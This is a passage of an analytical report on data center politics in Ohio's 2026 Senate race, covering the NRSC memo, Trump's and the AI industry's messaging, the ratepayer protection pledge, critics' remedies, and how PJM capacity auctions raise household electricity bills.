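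Husted stated his position most clearly in his speech that day. He argued that if Americans believed every new data center would raise their bills, "public opposition will grow, communities will reject plans, construction will slow" and China would gain ground. He wanted to protect ratepayers partly so that construction could continue. This was a more practical response to the backlash than the NRSC's request for better explanations, because it tried to remove one cause of the complaint.

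Republican leaders scheduled a formal vote for September 30. They needed 60 votes to take up the bill and got 57, with 43 against. Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock were the only Democrats to vote for it. Senators were about to leave Washington to campaign, so the bill was effectively dead for the rest of the race, according to Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Husted had told them the bill was "the only path that we can take today" to lower electricity prices.

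Each party accused the other of playing politics. John Thune, the Republican leader, said it was hard to see any Democratic motive except denying Republicans an election-year win. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted data centers to cover their costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim." Democrats also treated the bill as campaign aid for Husted. Talking Points Memo's *Dems Block Data Center Bill Designed to Boost Husted’s Campaign* also described the bill that way, calling it little more than "a press release to state utility regulators."

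Both accusations have some merit. Senate Democrats probably considered Brown's race, since nearly every House Democrat had just voted for the bill and it would have done ratepayers no obvious harm. But Husted could have told voters in October that he had made data centers pay, even though regulators would have had until the fall of 2028 to decide whether data centers should.

### Brown's record and the construction unions

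Brown had supported data centers in the past. In 2010, as a first-term senator, he secured $2.8 million for a research center near Dayton to develop water cooling for large data centers. In 2015 he issued a press release welcoming Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to New Albany. Husted's campaign and the Senate Leadership Fund, a super PAC that supports Republican Senate candidates, publicized his 2015 support.

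The comparison with Husted is weak. Brown issued one press release, while Husted promoted the industry for six years from an office that shared responsibility for the state's economic policy. Brown praised Amazon when data centers were uncontroversial and US electricity use was barely growing. Husted can say the same of his welcome for Google in 2019, but less easily of his support in 2023 and 2024, when he knew that AI was driving the demand. The 2015 release is more useful as evidence about Brown's motives, because he showed no sign of distrusting data centers until large numbers of voters did.

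He was also slow to attack data centers because the unions that build them want the work. Dorsey Hager, who leads the building trades council for the Columbus area, estimated in May that data centers made up at least 40% of his members' hours. At least six witnesses from construction unions supported the industry at a June 8 hearing, according to the list for the Ohio House's *Select Committee on Data Centers Committee Meeting* (2026). One of them, Terry Joyce of the Cleveland building trades, said data centers meant "hundreds of family-sustaining jobs" in his part of the state, and that Meta's deal to buy power from a nuclear plant there would help keep the plant open.

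Brown took the risk anyway, and not all of the unions turned against him. The Ohio State Building and Construction Trades Council had endorsed him in March, before the ads, and almost two dozen unions had endorsed him by the time the Washington Examiner published *Jon Husted makes big-tent pitch to Ohio union workers*. Joyce's Cleveland council backed Husted, and ACT Ohio, the umbrella political organization for the building trades, was neutral in July. David Niven, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati who once wrote speeches for a Democratic governor, told Signal Ohio that the trades had become less loyal to Democrats and less able to deliver votes. If he is right, Brown had less to lose than he would have had ten years earlier. When Signal Ohio asked Brown for a statement, he repeated his attack on Husted and didn't address the unions' argument about jobs.

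The unions may also help explain why Brown never called for a moratorium, though 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new construction in a Bowling Green State University poll that Sivaraman cites. Brown did not answer when Sivaraman asked about Amy Acton's conditional moratorium. A group called Conserve Ohio is collecting signatures to put a moratorium on the 2027 ballot. Austin Baurichter, one of its volunteers, compared both Senate candidates' promises to handing an umbrella to someone drowning in a flood. He estimated that 65% of the group's members were conservatives or Trump voters, and said that any reasonable opponent of data centers would be choosing the "lesser of two evils" in the Senate race.

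### Two similar platforms

By the fall the candidates agreed on most of what should happen next.

| Issue | Brown | Husted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity costs | Data centers should pay the full cost of the power they use | Data centers should pay; states should consider a rule on the cost of new equipment | Sivaraman |
| Ohio's sales-tax exemption | End it | Stop awarding it for new construction | Signal Ohio; WYSU |
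| Where to build | A local decision, with residents told what is at stake | A local decision | Sivaraman |
| Water | Treat it properly and recirculate it | Recycle all of it | Sivaraman; WCPO |
| Source of power | Supported clean energy as a senator; no stated position for data centers | Fossil fuels and nuclear; considers wind and solar inadequate | Sivaraman |
| Moratorium | No stated position | Has not supported one | Sivaraman |

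The candidates' proposals differed most clearly on energy sources, which were not the subject of Brown's ads. Brown also took a stronger position on electricity costs, promising to make the companies pay, while Husted's bill asked states to consider it. But Brown did not explain how a senator would get around the states' control of rates. An Ohioan who compared only the proposals would have had little reason to switch candidates over data centers.

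Brown therefore needed voters to compare the two men's records, which differed much more than their proposals. Husted needed voters to focus on the proposals, or to decide that Brown was equally compromised. But each time Husted moved toward Brown's position, he conceded that the old policy had been a mistake, and he had been one of its most visible supporters.

### How the campaigns used the memo

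The memo helped Brown focus the argument on records. When his campaign manager, Patrick Eisenhauer, said that Husted was "begging" corporate friends for a bailout, he was answering the first ad's question about whom Husted worked for. He also adapted the memo's most quoted phrase, which described the industry's "toxic brand," to attack Husted's "toxic record." He added that Husted had "blamed families" for utility rates that Husted himself had caused, probably referring to the podcast. The attack's weakness is that the NRSC sent the memo, and nobody has shown that Husted asked for it.

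The memo was of little use to Husted because in it his own party called data centers an anchor around his neck. WVXU reported that his campaign dismissed the idea that data centers would decide the race and returned to his bill, local control and Brown's years in Congress. The campaign did not repeat the committee's complaint that the companies had explained themselves badly, although Husted had said much the same in July. Repeating it in August would have meant publicly agreeing that he needed the industry's help.

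## The case made by Trump and the AI industry: useful projects, badly explained

President Trump and the companies building data centers largely agreed with the NRSC about the problem. They argued that data centers bring local jobs and tax revenue, that the country needs the computing power to stay ahead of China, and that the companies can pay for their own electricity. If they are right, a town that refuses a data center is turning down a good offer, perhaps because nobody has explained it properly.

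### What Trump told communities

In March, Trump said at a White House signing ceremony that data centers "need some PR help," according to BingX's *US Tech Giants Sign White House "Ratepayer Protection" Pledge*, a news item from a cryptocurrency exchange. He said much the same on August 19, that data centers could use "a little public relations help," and this sounded like a reply to the memo because it had leaked that day.

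Trump used the rest of his August 19 remarks to encourage local officials to accept data centers. He told the cryptocurrency executives that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" one, because the jobs and taxes were "enormous." Anyone who refused one would be "left behind because there are plenty of places that want it," ABC News quoted him as saying. In a radio interview taped the same day with Michael Cohen, his former lawyer, Trump said communities that turned data centers away were "making a mistake," according to *Trump defends AI data center buildout amid pushback* (Deutscher, 2026).

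He had made a longer version of the argument on July 15, the day after New York imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centers that use 50 megawatts or more. In a social media post, he called data centers "Money Machines" and "LIQUID GOLD" and said Arizona, Florida, Texas and Alabama would be glad to have the ones New York had refused, according to Reuters' *Trump criticizes New York data center moratorium* (2026). He also gave companies the job of persuading people almost four weeks before the NRSC did. "You have to convince your community," he told a gathering of governors and executives on July 23, according to Boak and Daly's *Trump expands a voluntary pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills* (2026).

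Trump's harshest post came on August 31. He wrote that a community would oppose data centers only if its people wanted to end up "backwards and poor," and that otherwise they should "let Data Reign." ABC7 Los Angeles used that phrase in the headline of its report, *'Let Data Reign'* (2026).

Trump's two main arguments don't fit together easily. In his August 31 post, reproduced in Griffing's *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers* (2026), he wrote that plenty of other places wanted data centers and that China "could not be happier" with the movement against them. If other places are eager, a town that refuses loses some money but doesn't harm the country. Refusals help China only if so many places refuse that the companies run short of sites. That was easier to imagine by late August. Texas was one of the four states Trump had named in July, but its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had since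 issued an order that would temporarily halt about 1,800 projects, according to McDowell News' *Data center politics* (2026). Trump called the state's new stance "a mistake."

Democrats also used Trump's remarks against Republicans. In Nevada, Aaron Ford, a Democrat who was running for governor, quickly cited the August 19 comments to accuse the Republican incumbent, Joe Lombardo, of being in "lockstep" with Trump on data centers. James Henson, who directs the Texas Politics Project at the University of Texas, called the White House "tone deaf at best" in AsiaOne's *Trump keeps embracing data centres even as they become toxic* (2026). Talk of tax revenue might persuade a mayor with a budget to balance, but a farmer worried about his well probably won't change his mind because the president has called people like him backward.

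### The ratepayer protection pledge

Trump did have an answer to the complaint about electricity bills. He presented the ratepayer protection pledge to Congress in February, during the State of the Union, and seven companies signed it on March 4: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. In its summary of the pledge, the Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2026), lists five commitments:

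- Build, bring or buy new power supplies for their data centers.

- Pay for all the new power lines and other delivery equipment that the data centers need.

- Negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and pay them whether or not the data centers use the electricity.

- Hire and train local workers.

- Work with grid operators to keep power reliable, including by making backup generators available during shortages.

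The administration expanded the pledge on July 23. Boak and Daly reported that the signers by then included 23 governors and at least 187 companies, among them 55 utilities and 27 data center developers. American Electric Power, the parent company of AEP Ohio, signed the pledge. EPA said the pledge would now cover 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses.

If the companies keep the first three promises, they will address both ways a data center can raise other people's bills. New supply would offset the new demand that pushes up the market price, and the companies rather than households would pay for the substations and lines. The weakness is that demand is growing now and new plants take years to build.

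Trump also promised more than the companies did. He said bills would "actually come down" because data centers would have electricity left over for the grid. None of the five commitments requires a company to produce a surplus or give one away. The closest commitment is the promise about backup generators, which applies to shortages.

The pledge is not enforceable on its own. Trump issued a proclamation at the signing, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). In it, he wrote that the companies "guarantee" that their energy needs will not raise household electricity costs, but also that they will negotiate their rates "voluntarily." He declared the pledge national policy and recorded that seven companies had accepted it, but he set no penalty for breaking it and named no official to check compliance.

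Nick Zenkin, an energy analyst, said in Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug* that federal energy regulators have no authority to enforce the pledge's commitments. State utility commissions could write them into the terms on which data centers get power, but the pledge doesn't require them to. Until someone turns the pledge into contracts or tariffs, he said, "it's basically a big press event." Travis Fisher of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a similar criticism of both the pledge and the House version of Husted's bill in Cato's *Data center ratepayer measures lack enforcement Cato energy expert says*, calling this the "thoughts and prayers" approach.

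The White House's web page *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* acknowledges doubts about enforcement and answers that the state regulators, electricity buyers and electricity sellers who set power prices have now all made commitments. A utility and a data center developer that have both publicly accepted the principle should find it easier to agree on a contract. But a household whose bill rises anyway cannot use the proclamation to make any of these parties pay.

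Klaus and MacCarthy (2026) took a more favorable view in *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement*, written for Brookings. They called the pledge, combined with separate state tariffs for data centers, a "viable framework" that state legislatures, utility commissions and governors would have to make enforceable. In central Ohio, AEP Ohio's tariff is already a binding version of the third commitment. The four technology companies that had opposed the settlement behind that tariff and offered an alternative all later signed the pledge. A company gives up much less by signing a general promise than by accepting a minimum payment that regulators can enforce.

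The administration took a separate step that could affect the capacity charge more. EPA said that in January 2026 the White House reached an agreement with Mid-Atlantic governors over PJM, the grid operator whose wholesale market includes Ohio. The plan would add more than $15 billion of new power plants, cap what existing plants can earn in the capacity market, and require data centers to pay for the plants built for them. If PJM puts those terms into its rules, the companies will have to follow them whether or not they signed anything.

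### The Pike County project

The project in Piketon, Pike County, is the best example of what the industry can offer Ohio. SB Energy is building the campus, OpenAI will be the customer, and Nvidia has provided a guarantee. OpenAI and Nvidia announced their roles in the project, their most ambitious data center, in the same week that the NRSC, in its memo, asked companies to explain why a community should want one.

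In the announcement Deutscher cites, OpenAI promises 35,000 construction jobs over six years and about 2,500 permanent ones. If the construction figure counts each year of work as a separate job, it amounts to fewer than 6,000 workers at a time. The permanent jobs may matter more locally. Pike County had about 27,000 residents at the 2020 census, so 2,500 lasting jobs would be a very large addition, even if many of the workers commuted from outside the county.

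The planned power arrangements are also unusually generous. Deutscher reported that a dedicated $33 billion power plant will supply the campus and that OpenAI intends to spend another $4 billion on transmission lines and related infrastructure. Together that is nearly as much as the Ohio Consumers' Counsel expected developers to invest in data centers across the whole state by 2030. If the plant is large enough and ready in time, the campus won't have to compete with households for existing supply. Building on Piketon's Cold War uranium enrichment site can also avoid using farmland, which has caused many fights elsewhere.

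Tax revenue is harder to judge in advance. Trump promised "tremendous tax revenue" for the towns that accept data centers, and a campus worth tens of billions of dollars could transform the budget of a small county and its schools. The amount collected depends on the tax breaks that state and local officials grant.

The China argument is about national rather than local benefits. In his March proclamation, Trump wrote that data centers must be built in the United States so that Americans "do not become reliant on foreign industries." AI companies need computing power both to develop new models and to serve customers, so a country that stops building could fall behind in both. Boak and Daly add that data center construction has been one of the main sources of US economic growth, and that a slowdown could threaten that growth. A resident might accept all of this and still ask why his township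 should make the sacrifice, so the industry needs the local benefits to be real.

Piketon is not typical, though. An ordinary data center in a Columbus suburb employs far fewer people and draws its power from the same grid as its neighbors. The pledge may not cover data centers already operating or under construction, since Latitude Media found its terms unclear on this point. Even a dedicated plant has drawbacks for the people who live beside it. Deutscher reported that in July the federal government exempted plants that power data centers from its Acid Rain Program, a group of air quality rules, to give companies more freedom over where and how quickly they build.

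### How the industry tried to win people over

The companies were already trying to win public support before the NRSC warned that they had a problem. Developers held open houses, offered local grants and in some cases dropped the secrecy agreements that had kept officials from discussing their plans. Technology companies also put millions of dollars into training construction workers. Meta committed $115 million to a program that pays for courses, lodging and stipends for future electricians, plumbers and fiber-optic technicians.

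The figure for Meta comes from *Evaluating Data Center Policy*, a letter from the Consumer Choice Center to the Ohio legislature's select committee on data centers. The center, a pro-market advocacy group, argued that the public misunderstands how data centers use resources. It wrote that their steady electricity use makes planning easier for utilities, and that newer cooling systems recirculate their water. It also claimed that places with many data centers have not seen the steepest price increases, and blamed those increases on bad state energy policy.

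The last claim was awkward to make in Ohio, which has many data centers and fast-rising electric bills. The letter also leaves out a drawback of a steady load. A data center that runs around the clock is still running when demand peaks, and peak demand drives the capacity charge. The center's recommendation was more useful than its corrections. It urged legislators to model Ohio law on the ratepayer protection pledge, and such a law would provide the enforcement that the pledge lacks.

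In *Tech Signs the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, the technology trade group NetChoice valued the pledge partly for giving communities "a simple and clear message" that the companies that build data centers will take responsibility for powering them. In May 2026, EPA also launched an online map that lets anyone look up which agency issues each environmental permit at a given location. The map could help residents who feel shut out of decisions, though it is more useful for fighting a permit than for deciding whether to welcome a project.

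In person, the industry's best advocates were often people it employed indirectly. Levy reported that union members regularly attend packed council meetings and answer complaints in ways that technology and development executives rarely do. An electrician who lives nearby can speak about his own wages, and neighbors may trust him more than a visiting executive. But he can't tell them how much water the finished building will use or promise that the company will pay for a new substation.

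The industry's political money, including what the super PAC Leading the Future raised, mostly went toward influencing AI regulation rather than explaining data centers. ABC News reported that AI companies had spent millions supporting and opposing congressional candidates over the regulation of AI. That spending can help elect legislators who want lighter rules, but it does little to inform families outside Columbus about who will pay for the power lines. The largest known spending by a technology industry on the Ohio race itself came from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC, which had a different grievance against Brown.

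Venture capital investor Chamath Palihapitiya responded publicly to the memo. He called the situation "a powder keg" and said AI companies had "failed miserably" at the most basic work of promoting themselves, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. His criticism was close to the committee's, and it carried some weight because he invests in technology. But he was speaking for himself, and he had the same blind spot as the committee. An investor who thinks a product is good will naturally blame poor sales on the marketing. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, was more cautious and thought messaging had limits.

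Build American AI's campaign in battleground states came closest to what the NRSC had asked for, though the group did not aim it at particular races. It is unclear whether any company that received the memo replied privately to the committee or paid for advertising in Ohio because of it.

### From explanation to payment

By the fall, Republicans were talking less about how companies described data centers and more about what companies should give in return for them. Vice President JD Vance had begun this shift on August 31, when reporters asked him about Trump's "backwards and poor" post. He said that "probably 99%" of the backlash came from areas where a data center meant higher bills, and that data centers would not be very controversial if they put power back into the grid, ABC7 Los Angeles reported. His percentage was surely a guess, and it barely accounts for people who object to noise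 or water use. But he was describing a cost problem, which better publicity would not solve.

John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, went further in September, telling a South Dakota television station that data centers should take care of their own power everywhere and "shouldn't be going places where there isn't support for them at the local level."

Trump changed his message 13 days before the election, on October 21. He wrote that large new data centers "are mandated by me to make their own electricity" and to give or sell any excess to the local community or the grid. *Trump tells US tech companies to power their own data centers* (Quasim, 2026) reported that he then advised companies that wanted their data centers to be popular to pay a "dividend" to the community or the people in it. Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Desperate Data Center Pivot*, a left-leaning commentary, interpreted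 the post as a late surrender to the position other Republicans had wanted him to take for months.

That is only partly right. In his July 15 post, Trump had already written that data centers "must pay for their own Water and Power" and that anything left over would go back to the state and community. Reuters' *Trump says companies should pay 'dividend' to communities* (2026) traces the demand for private power plants to February. The word "mandated" also added little, because a social media post does not bind a company and the March pledge lets companies buy their electricity as well as make it.

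Trump had not proposed the dividend before, and his reason for it was also new. He wrote, without giving examples, that he had seen "highly unpopular" data centers become "extremely popular when a financial deal is struck." If he was right, though, the opponents in those places had understood the first offer and were holding out for a better one. Trump had told communities in August to take the deal, but by October he was telling companies to improve it. Two Ohio Republicans, Husted and Vivek Ramaswamy, had already taken that position during the summer.

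Some companies were already moving in the same direction. Amazon and Meta had each recently pledged to invest at least $1 billion in the communities that host their data centers, Quasim reported. In the days before Trump's post, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a fund for the "public good," and Elon Musk pledged one share of SpaceX to "every kid in America." Reuters described both as plans to share some of the gains from the AI boom. The timing doesn't show that the memo prompted these pledges, and a fund whose spending a company controls differs from a check to each household.

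Payments to host communities also reach only some of the people with a complaint. A dividend in Pike County might persuade residents there to accept years of construction traffic and a very large power plant. It would not help a family in Toledo whose bill goes up because data centers elsewhere have raised the price of power, and that family could also vote in the Senate race.

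## The critics' case: the memo mistook a grievance for an image problem

A company that offers its neighbors a dividend accepts that they have reason to complain, but the NRSC wrote about Ohioans mainly as people with a bad impression of data centers. Its critics thought this was the basic error. They argued that a party in trouble over a policy should change the policy, that Republicans were relying on an industry they ought to regulate, and that publicity from companies residents didn't trust would come too late.

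### Publicity in place of policy

In *Leaked Memo Shows Republicans Begging AI Companies to Fix Public Hatred*, published by the left-wing news site Truthout, Zhang (2026) reported that the NRSC had "begged" AI companies for help because backing data centers was hurting Republican candidates. In her account, unlike the committee's, the damage came from the party's support for data centers, which the party could withdraw without help from Google or Meta.

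Before the memo leaked, some conservatives already wanted a change of policy. A column in the conservative outlet The Blaze faulted Ohio Republicans for leaving for the summer without keeping their promise to repeal the state's tax breaks for data centers. Even a House bill to halve the sales-tax exemption for new projects stalled, according to Baram, a reporter for Capital & Main, although the Republican Speaker, Matt Huffman, supported it. Republicans control the legislature, so after DeWine's 2025 veto they could have tried again to change the law before anyone wrote to AI companies.

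Tony Fabrizio, Trump's longtime pollster, worked out the most detailed alternative. In a September 14 memo to Republican candidates, which Isenstadt obtained, he called unqualified support for more data centers "a losing position" and offered a three-step script. Candidates should first acknowledge voters' worries about bills, the power grid and water, then refuse to back projects that families would have to subsidize. Finally, they should say that a project can go ahead only if the company supplies its own power, protects ratepayers and safeguards local water. Fabrizio insisted that candidates present these conditions as enforceable rules, not voluntary commitments. He also warned them against leading with jobs or China, two of Trump's favorite arguments.

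Fabrizio was advising candidates, not reviewing the NRSC's memo, but his approach was nearly the opposite of the committee's. He wanted candidates to adopt voters' concerns "as the approval standard," while the committee wanted companies to change how voters saw data centers. In his polling, 61% of registered voters favored allowing construction with conditions and 28% favored prohibiting it, but voters opposed further construction without conditions by 65% to 24%. Support depended on the terms, which weakens the argument that the problem was how data centers were described. However, Fabrizio is a party pollster, and respondents could each imagine the conditions they preferred.

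The best reply is that the committee treated publicity and policy as connected. It told companies to explain "who pays," and a company can't answer that well unless it does pay. The committee's poll comparison included a Republican candidate who would allow only data centers that covered their own utilities, and Zhang herself reported that the committee told candidates to focus on ideas of that kind. Some residents also do need an explanation. Someone in Columbus who has never heard of AEP Ohio's tariff, for example, may blame large new data centers for costs they are already covering.

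That reply only partly answers the critics. The AEP tariff covers power lines and not the market price of electricity, so a full explanation would include some bad news. The committee also asked companies to fix how Ohioans "see them," but in the published passages it didn't ask them to accept a binding rule, which Fabrizio considered essential.

The memo's friendlier readers mostly praised something other than its advice on publicity. Downs found "an important insight" for politicians who want to represent the public, but she was referring to the passage on local votes and paying for utilities. Brookings supported the committee's forecast, writing that losses for candidates who favored data centers might lead to more moratoriums. Ryan James Girdusky, a Republican strategist and podcaster, and Governor DeWine came closer to defending the memo's diagnosis of an image problem. Girdusky said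 the industry "didn't do a good enough job explaining anything," according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. DeWine told WCPO that people who talk about data centers sometimes "don't realize they're using them every day." He is surely right, but people who use data centers can still object to paying for a substation.

### A party turning to an industry for help

Brown's campaign manager accused Husted of begging corporate friends for a bailout. The Ohio Democratic Party responded more conventionally, by criticizing what Husted did in office. Its spokesman, Tony Wen, said Ohioans would hold Husted accountable for higher utility bills, ABC News reported.

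Democrats in other states were already connecting Republicans to the industry's money. In Texas, James Talarico and Gina Hinojosa, the party's candidates for senator and governor, held events accusing their opponents of taking donations from data center interests while backing expansion. Voters who believed the accusation would not have been surprised to learn Republicans were asking AI companies for help.

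In the NRSC's defense, parties routinely depend on outside allies, and asking a company to explain its own buildings is legal. Democrats also got help when an environmental group sent their campaign committees advice on data centers a week later. But the NRSC's request looked worse, even if it was proper, because the environmental group volunteered its advice, while the NRSC approached companies whose taxes and electricity rates politicians help to set.

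However, this criticism is about motive, and a committee desperate for a rescue can still be right about why its candidate is in trouble. The criticism has less bearing than any other objection to the memo on whether the committee understood Ohio's voters, though it was probably the most useful to Democrats.

### Too late, and from the wrong people

In an August 19 social media post quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, pollster Adam Carlson wrote that technology firms' charm offensives would have worked better if they had begun before the "(very predictable) local backlash." Instead, he wrote, the firms "got greedy," and now "it's probably too late." Common Dreams also cites an Axios report that technology insiders privately admitted they couldn't find a message that would shift opinion fast enough for the midterms.

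Carlson's view is closer to the committee's than it first appears. If a campaign would have been more effective earlier, then publicity can change minds about data centers, and the companies' mistake was to wait. The committee would answer that the companies still had time because Americans were "still making up their minds," a phrase Zhang quotes from the memo. That is hard to reconcile with the memo's reference to a "toxic brand." Both statements can be true if many people disliked data centers without feeling strongly about them, but Brown's ads were giving those people a reason to care. A late campaign could also help companies that need permits in 2027 or 2028, whether or not it helped Husted.

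Other critics doubted that the companies could ever persuade anyone. William Lawrence, a progressive activist who had just won the Democratic nomination for a Michigan House seat, said opposition to data centers was uniting "three-time Trump voters," environmentalists, opponents of vaccines and people who don't vote. He said this was because "none of us trust Big Tech to do right by our communities." Anna Greenberg, a Democratic pollster, called data centers "a physical manifestation" of people's problems with AI and the billionaires behind it.

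Leatra Harper, who runs an environmental group called the FreshWater Accountability Project, is fighting an $800 million Meta data center outside Bowling Green, Ohio. She told Baram that the resentment "might be as much about the billionaires" as about the buildings, and that people were angry at a government "bought and sold by moneyed interests." OPB reported that even Vivek Ramaswamy, the Republican candidate for governor, said the industry had "badly failed to earn the trust" of millions of Ohioans.

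The dispute in Ashville shows where such distrust can come from. The village council reached a tentative agreement with the developer EdgeConneX for two data centers and an 800-megawatt gas plant on about 195 acres of village property. Baram reports that the council declared the deal an emergency so that it would take effect at once, and exempted it from the village's moratorium. Residents gathered enough signatures for a referendum, but village leaders refused to forward the petition until the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously ordered them to on August 7. Brian Meyers, a bus technician who opposes the project, said he had learned about it from an announcement on the back of his water bill. Better information about tax revenue would have done little to reassure residents who thought the village was trying to keep them from voting.

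A different messenger doesn't always help. At the Millersport hearing, the leaders of several construction unions argued that data centers meant good jobs. Signal Ohio reported that the leaders had come from Columbus and that residents groaned at them, seeing them as outsiders who wouldn't have to breathe the fumes from the new gas plant.

Companies can address some of this distrust by making commitments that others can enforce. A utility can demand a deposit before it builds a power line, and regulators can enforce a minimum payment. The local vote in the committee's preferred policy would also help, because residents who doubted a developer could turn it down. These measures address the fear that a company will break its promises, but not the objection to its power over people's lives, and Lawrence said voters wouldn't be satisfied with half measures.

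Fabrizio's 61% suggests that most voters would accept a data center on the right terms. Greenberg observed that opinions depend largely on how close people live to the projects. That may explain the difference, because organizers spend their time with the neighbors and a national poll mostly reaches people who live nowhere near a site.

### A halt, a vote or strict conditions

Data center opponents who agree on little else attend the same hearings. Before one in Ashville, an environmental advocate, an "election integrity" activist and a longtime anti-vaccine lobbyist all told Signal Ohio to expect a lively evening. They agree that something is wrong more readily than they agree on a remedy.

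The most far-reaching proposal is a national freeze. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop new construction until Congress passes broad AI legislation on jobs, electricity prices and the environment, according to C3 News Mag's *Blocking Data Centers Won't Make Electricity Cheaper*. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* gives the main argument for acting nationally. When a data center connects to the grid in one town, bills can rise for every customer in the utility's service region, including those in towns that refused the project. Developers who meet resistance can also move to a neighboring district with weaker protections, as one did when it left Memphis for a site across the state line.

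Many Democrats thought a freeze went too far. Acharya and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Centrist group* that in April the centrist group Third Way called a moratorium "understandable" though "misguided" and urged the party to embrace data centers while accounting for their energy use. In June, few politicians of either party supported a pause or a ban. The Philadelphia Inquirer attributed the Democrats' hesitation to construction unions and the millions the industry had spent attacking its opponents. The gap then began to narrow. Ocasio-Cortez praised New York's moratorium in July, although her own bill would go further.

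A local vote appeals to people who care most about consent, and it has support in both parties. David Crowley, the Democratic nominee for governor of Wisconsin, wanted communities to decide, within state limits. He had narrowly beaten Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist who demanded a moratorium. In Michigan, Representative Tom Barrett, the Republican whom Lawrence was challenging, introduced a bill to preserve local control, according to Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026).

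As a remedy, local votes leave out people beyond the town line whose bills might rise, as AI Now points out, and they are hard to obtain in Ohio. In 2023 state lawmakers raised the number of signatures needed to force a referendum on township zoning from 8% of the last vote for governor to 35%. In a township where 2,000 people voted for governor, opponents now need 700 signatures instead of 160, and Harper said volunteers have only 30 days to collect them. The NRSC's promise of "a local vote of the people" would mean little in many Ohio townships unless legislators reversed that change.

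Both candidates for governor proposed to stop data center construction until certain conditions were met. Amy Acton's moratorium would last until data centers covered their utility costs, used only union labor, operated openly and brought jobs to former industrial areas. Ramaswamy promised free electricity and lower property taxes for host communities, and said he would issue an executive order to stop approving new projects until his plan became law. A developer could wait a long time under either plan.

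### Climate Power's advice to Democrats

On August 25, a week after the NRSC wrote to AI companies, Climate Power, a communications firm that works on climate politics, sent Democrats a memo on how to use the backlash. The Sierra Club, the League of Conservation Voters and the Center for American Progress Action Fund founded the firm, according to Axios' *Democrats see pollution as next data center battle line* (2026). Climate Power said it gave the memo to the Democratic National Committee and to the party's campaign organizations for the Senate, the House and governors. It also sent the memo to likely 2028 presidential candidates.

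Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* reports that Climate Power described public opinion on data centers as "cratering" and advised Democrats to say that Trump and Republicans had given them "a blank check" to raise bills, poison the air and drain the water. The group proposed that the party unite around three principles: technology companies should pay their own way, data centers should run on clean energy, and communities should have a "real say" and know how much water and energy a project will use.

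The NRSC and Climate Power both thought the issue could decide elections, and both favored making companies pay and giving communities a say. But the NRSC blamed the industry's reputation and asked companies to repair it, while Climate Power blamed elected Republicans and asked Democrats to run against them. Climate Power's advice was easier to follow, because a candidate can change his speech in an afternoon but companies don't have time to repair their reputation before November.

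The clearest policy difference was over clean energy. Climate Power had been telling campaigns since July that data centers running on clean power appealed to liberals, college-educated women, voters of color and younger men. *FACT CHECK*, its response to the ratepayer protection pledge, went further and claimed that Americans support data centers that run on clean energy but strongly oppose those that run on coal and gas. Given its founders, Climate Power has an obvious interest in that finding. Ohio policy was moving the other way. In June the state Senate voted 24–9 for a bill that would define "clean" energy to include some gas plants and, in practice, exclude wind and solar.

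The parties' similar positions on costs were a problem for Climate Power, since Democrats could hardly attack Republicans for a view they shared. The group answered that "Trump owns the party's position," whatever individual Republicans said. Jesse Lee, a senior adviser to the group, predicted that a Republican Congress would be an "army for data centers" on Trump's behalf. Trump made this easier to argue when, on the day Fabrizio sent out his careful script, he called the complaints "all a hoax" and said data centers "make people wealthy."

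Climate Power said Democrats could debate whether to seek "real, enforced guardrails" or a temporary moratorium. By not choosing between the two, it kept Third Way's allies and Ocasio-Cortez's on the same side until the election. But it also let Republicans keep describing the Democratic position as a total halt, as the NRSC had done in its poll.

After the election, another group, the Democratic-allied super PAC Guardrails Alliance, told every Democratic office in Congress that the anger went beyond bills and pollution. Its representative Shaunna Thomas said in Heatmap News' *How to Channel Voters' Anxieties About Data Centers* (2026) that voters had rejected "the forcing without consent of new technology" and its supporting buildings. She said the group had used polls and focus groups to ask Republicans and Democrats whether their frustration was only about unwanted buildings or also about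 AI. Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stricter rules on AI, so it had reason to favor the broader answer. If Thomas is right, Climate Power's "real say" would meet only part of the demand, because letting a town vote on a data center would not give it a vote on the technology inside.

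## Do data centers raise bills and pay their way in Ohio?

Data centers have raised electric bills in Ohio by hundreds of dollars per household so far, not the thousands that Brown's supporters claimed in their ads. The tax breaks have probably cost more than his supporters claimed. Anyone can check both claims against public figures, starting with the price power plants receive for being available.

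### From a PJM auction to a household bill

PJM Interconnection, the regional grid operator, serves all or part of 13 states, including Ohio, and the District of Columbia. It holds auctions to make sure that enough power plants will be available when demand peaks. PJM forecasts the peak for a future year, which runs from June through May, and plant owners name the price at which they will commit to being available. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant the same price. When the forecast rises, PJM has to accept more expensive offers, and the higher price goes to every accepted plant, including old ones that would have committed for much less. A modest increase in demand can therefore cost customers a great deal.

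The price is in dollars per megawatt-day, the payment for keeping one megawatt available for one day. It rose more than ninefold, from $28.92 for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a study by New Jersey's utility regulator. Utility Dive reported that the total charge to PJM's customers rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. In each of the next three auctions, the price reached a cap that PJM had set in coordination with governors and federal regulators. Without the cap, the price in the July 2026 auction would have been $554.72 instead of $325, according to a PJM simulation described in Power Magazine's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Falls Short of Reliability Standard*.

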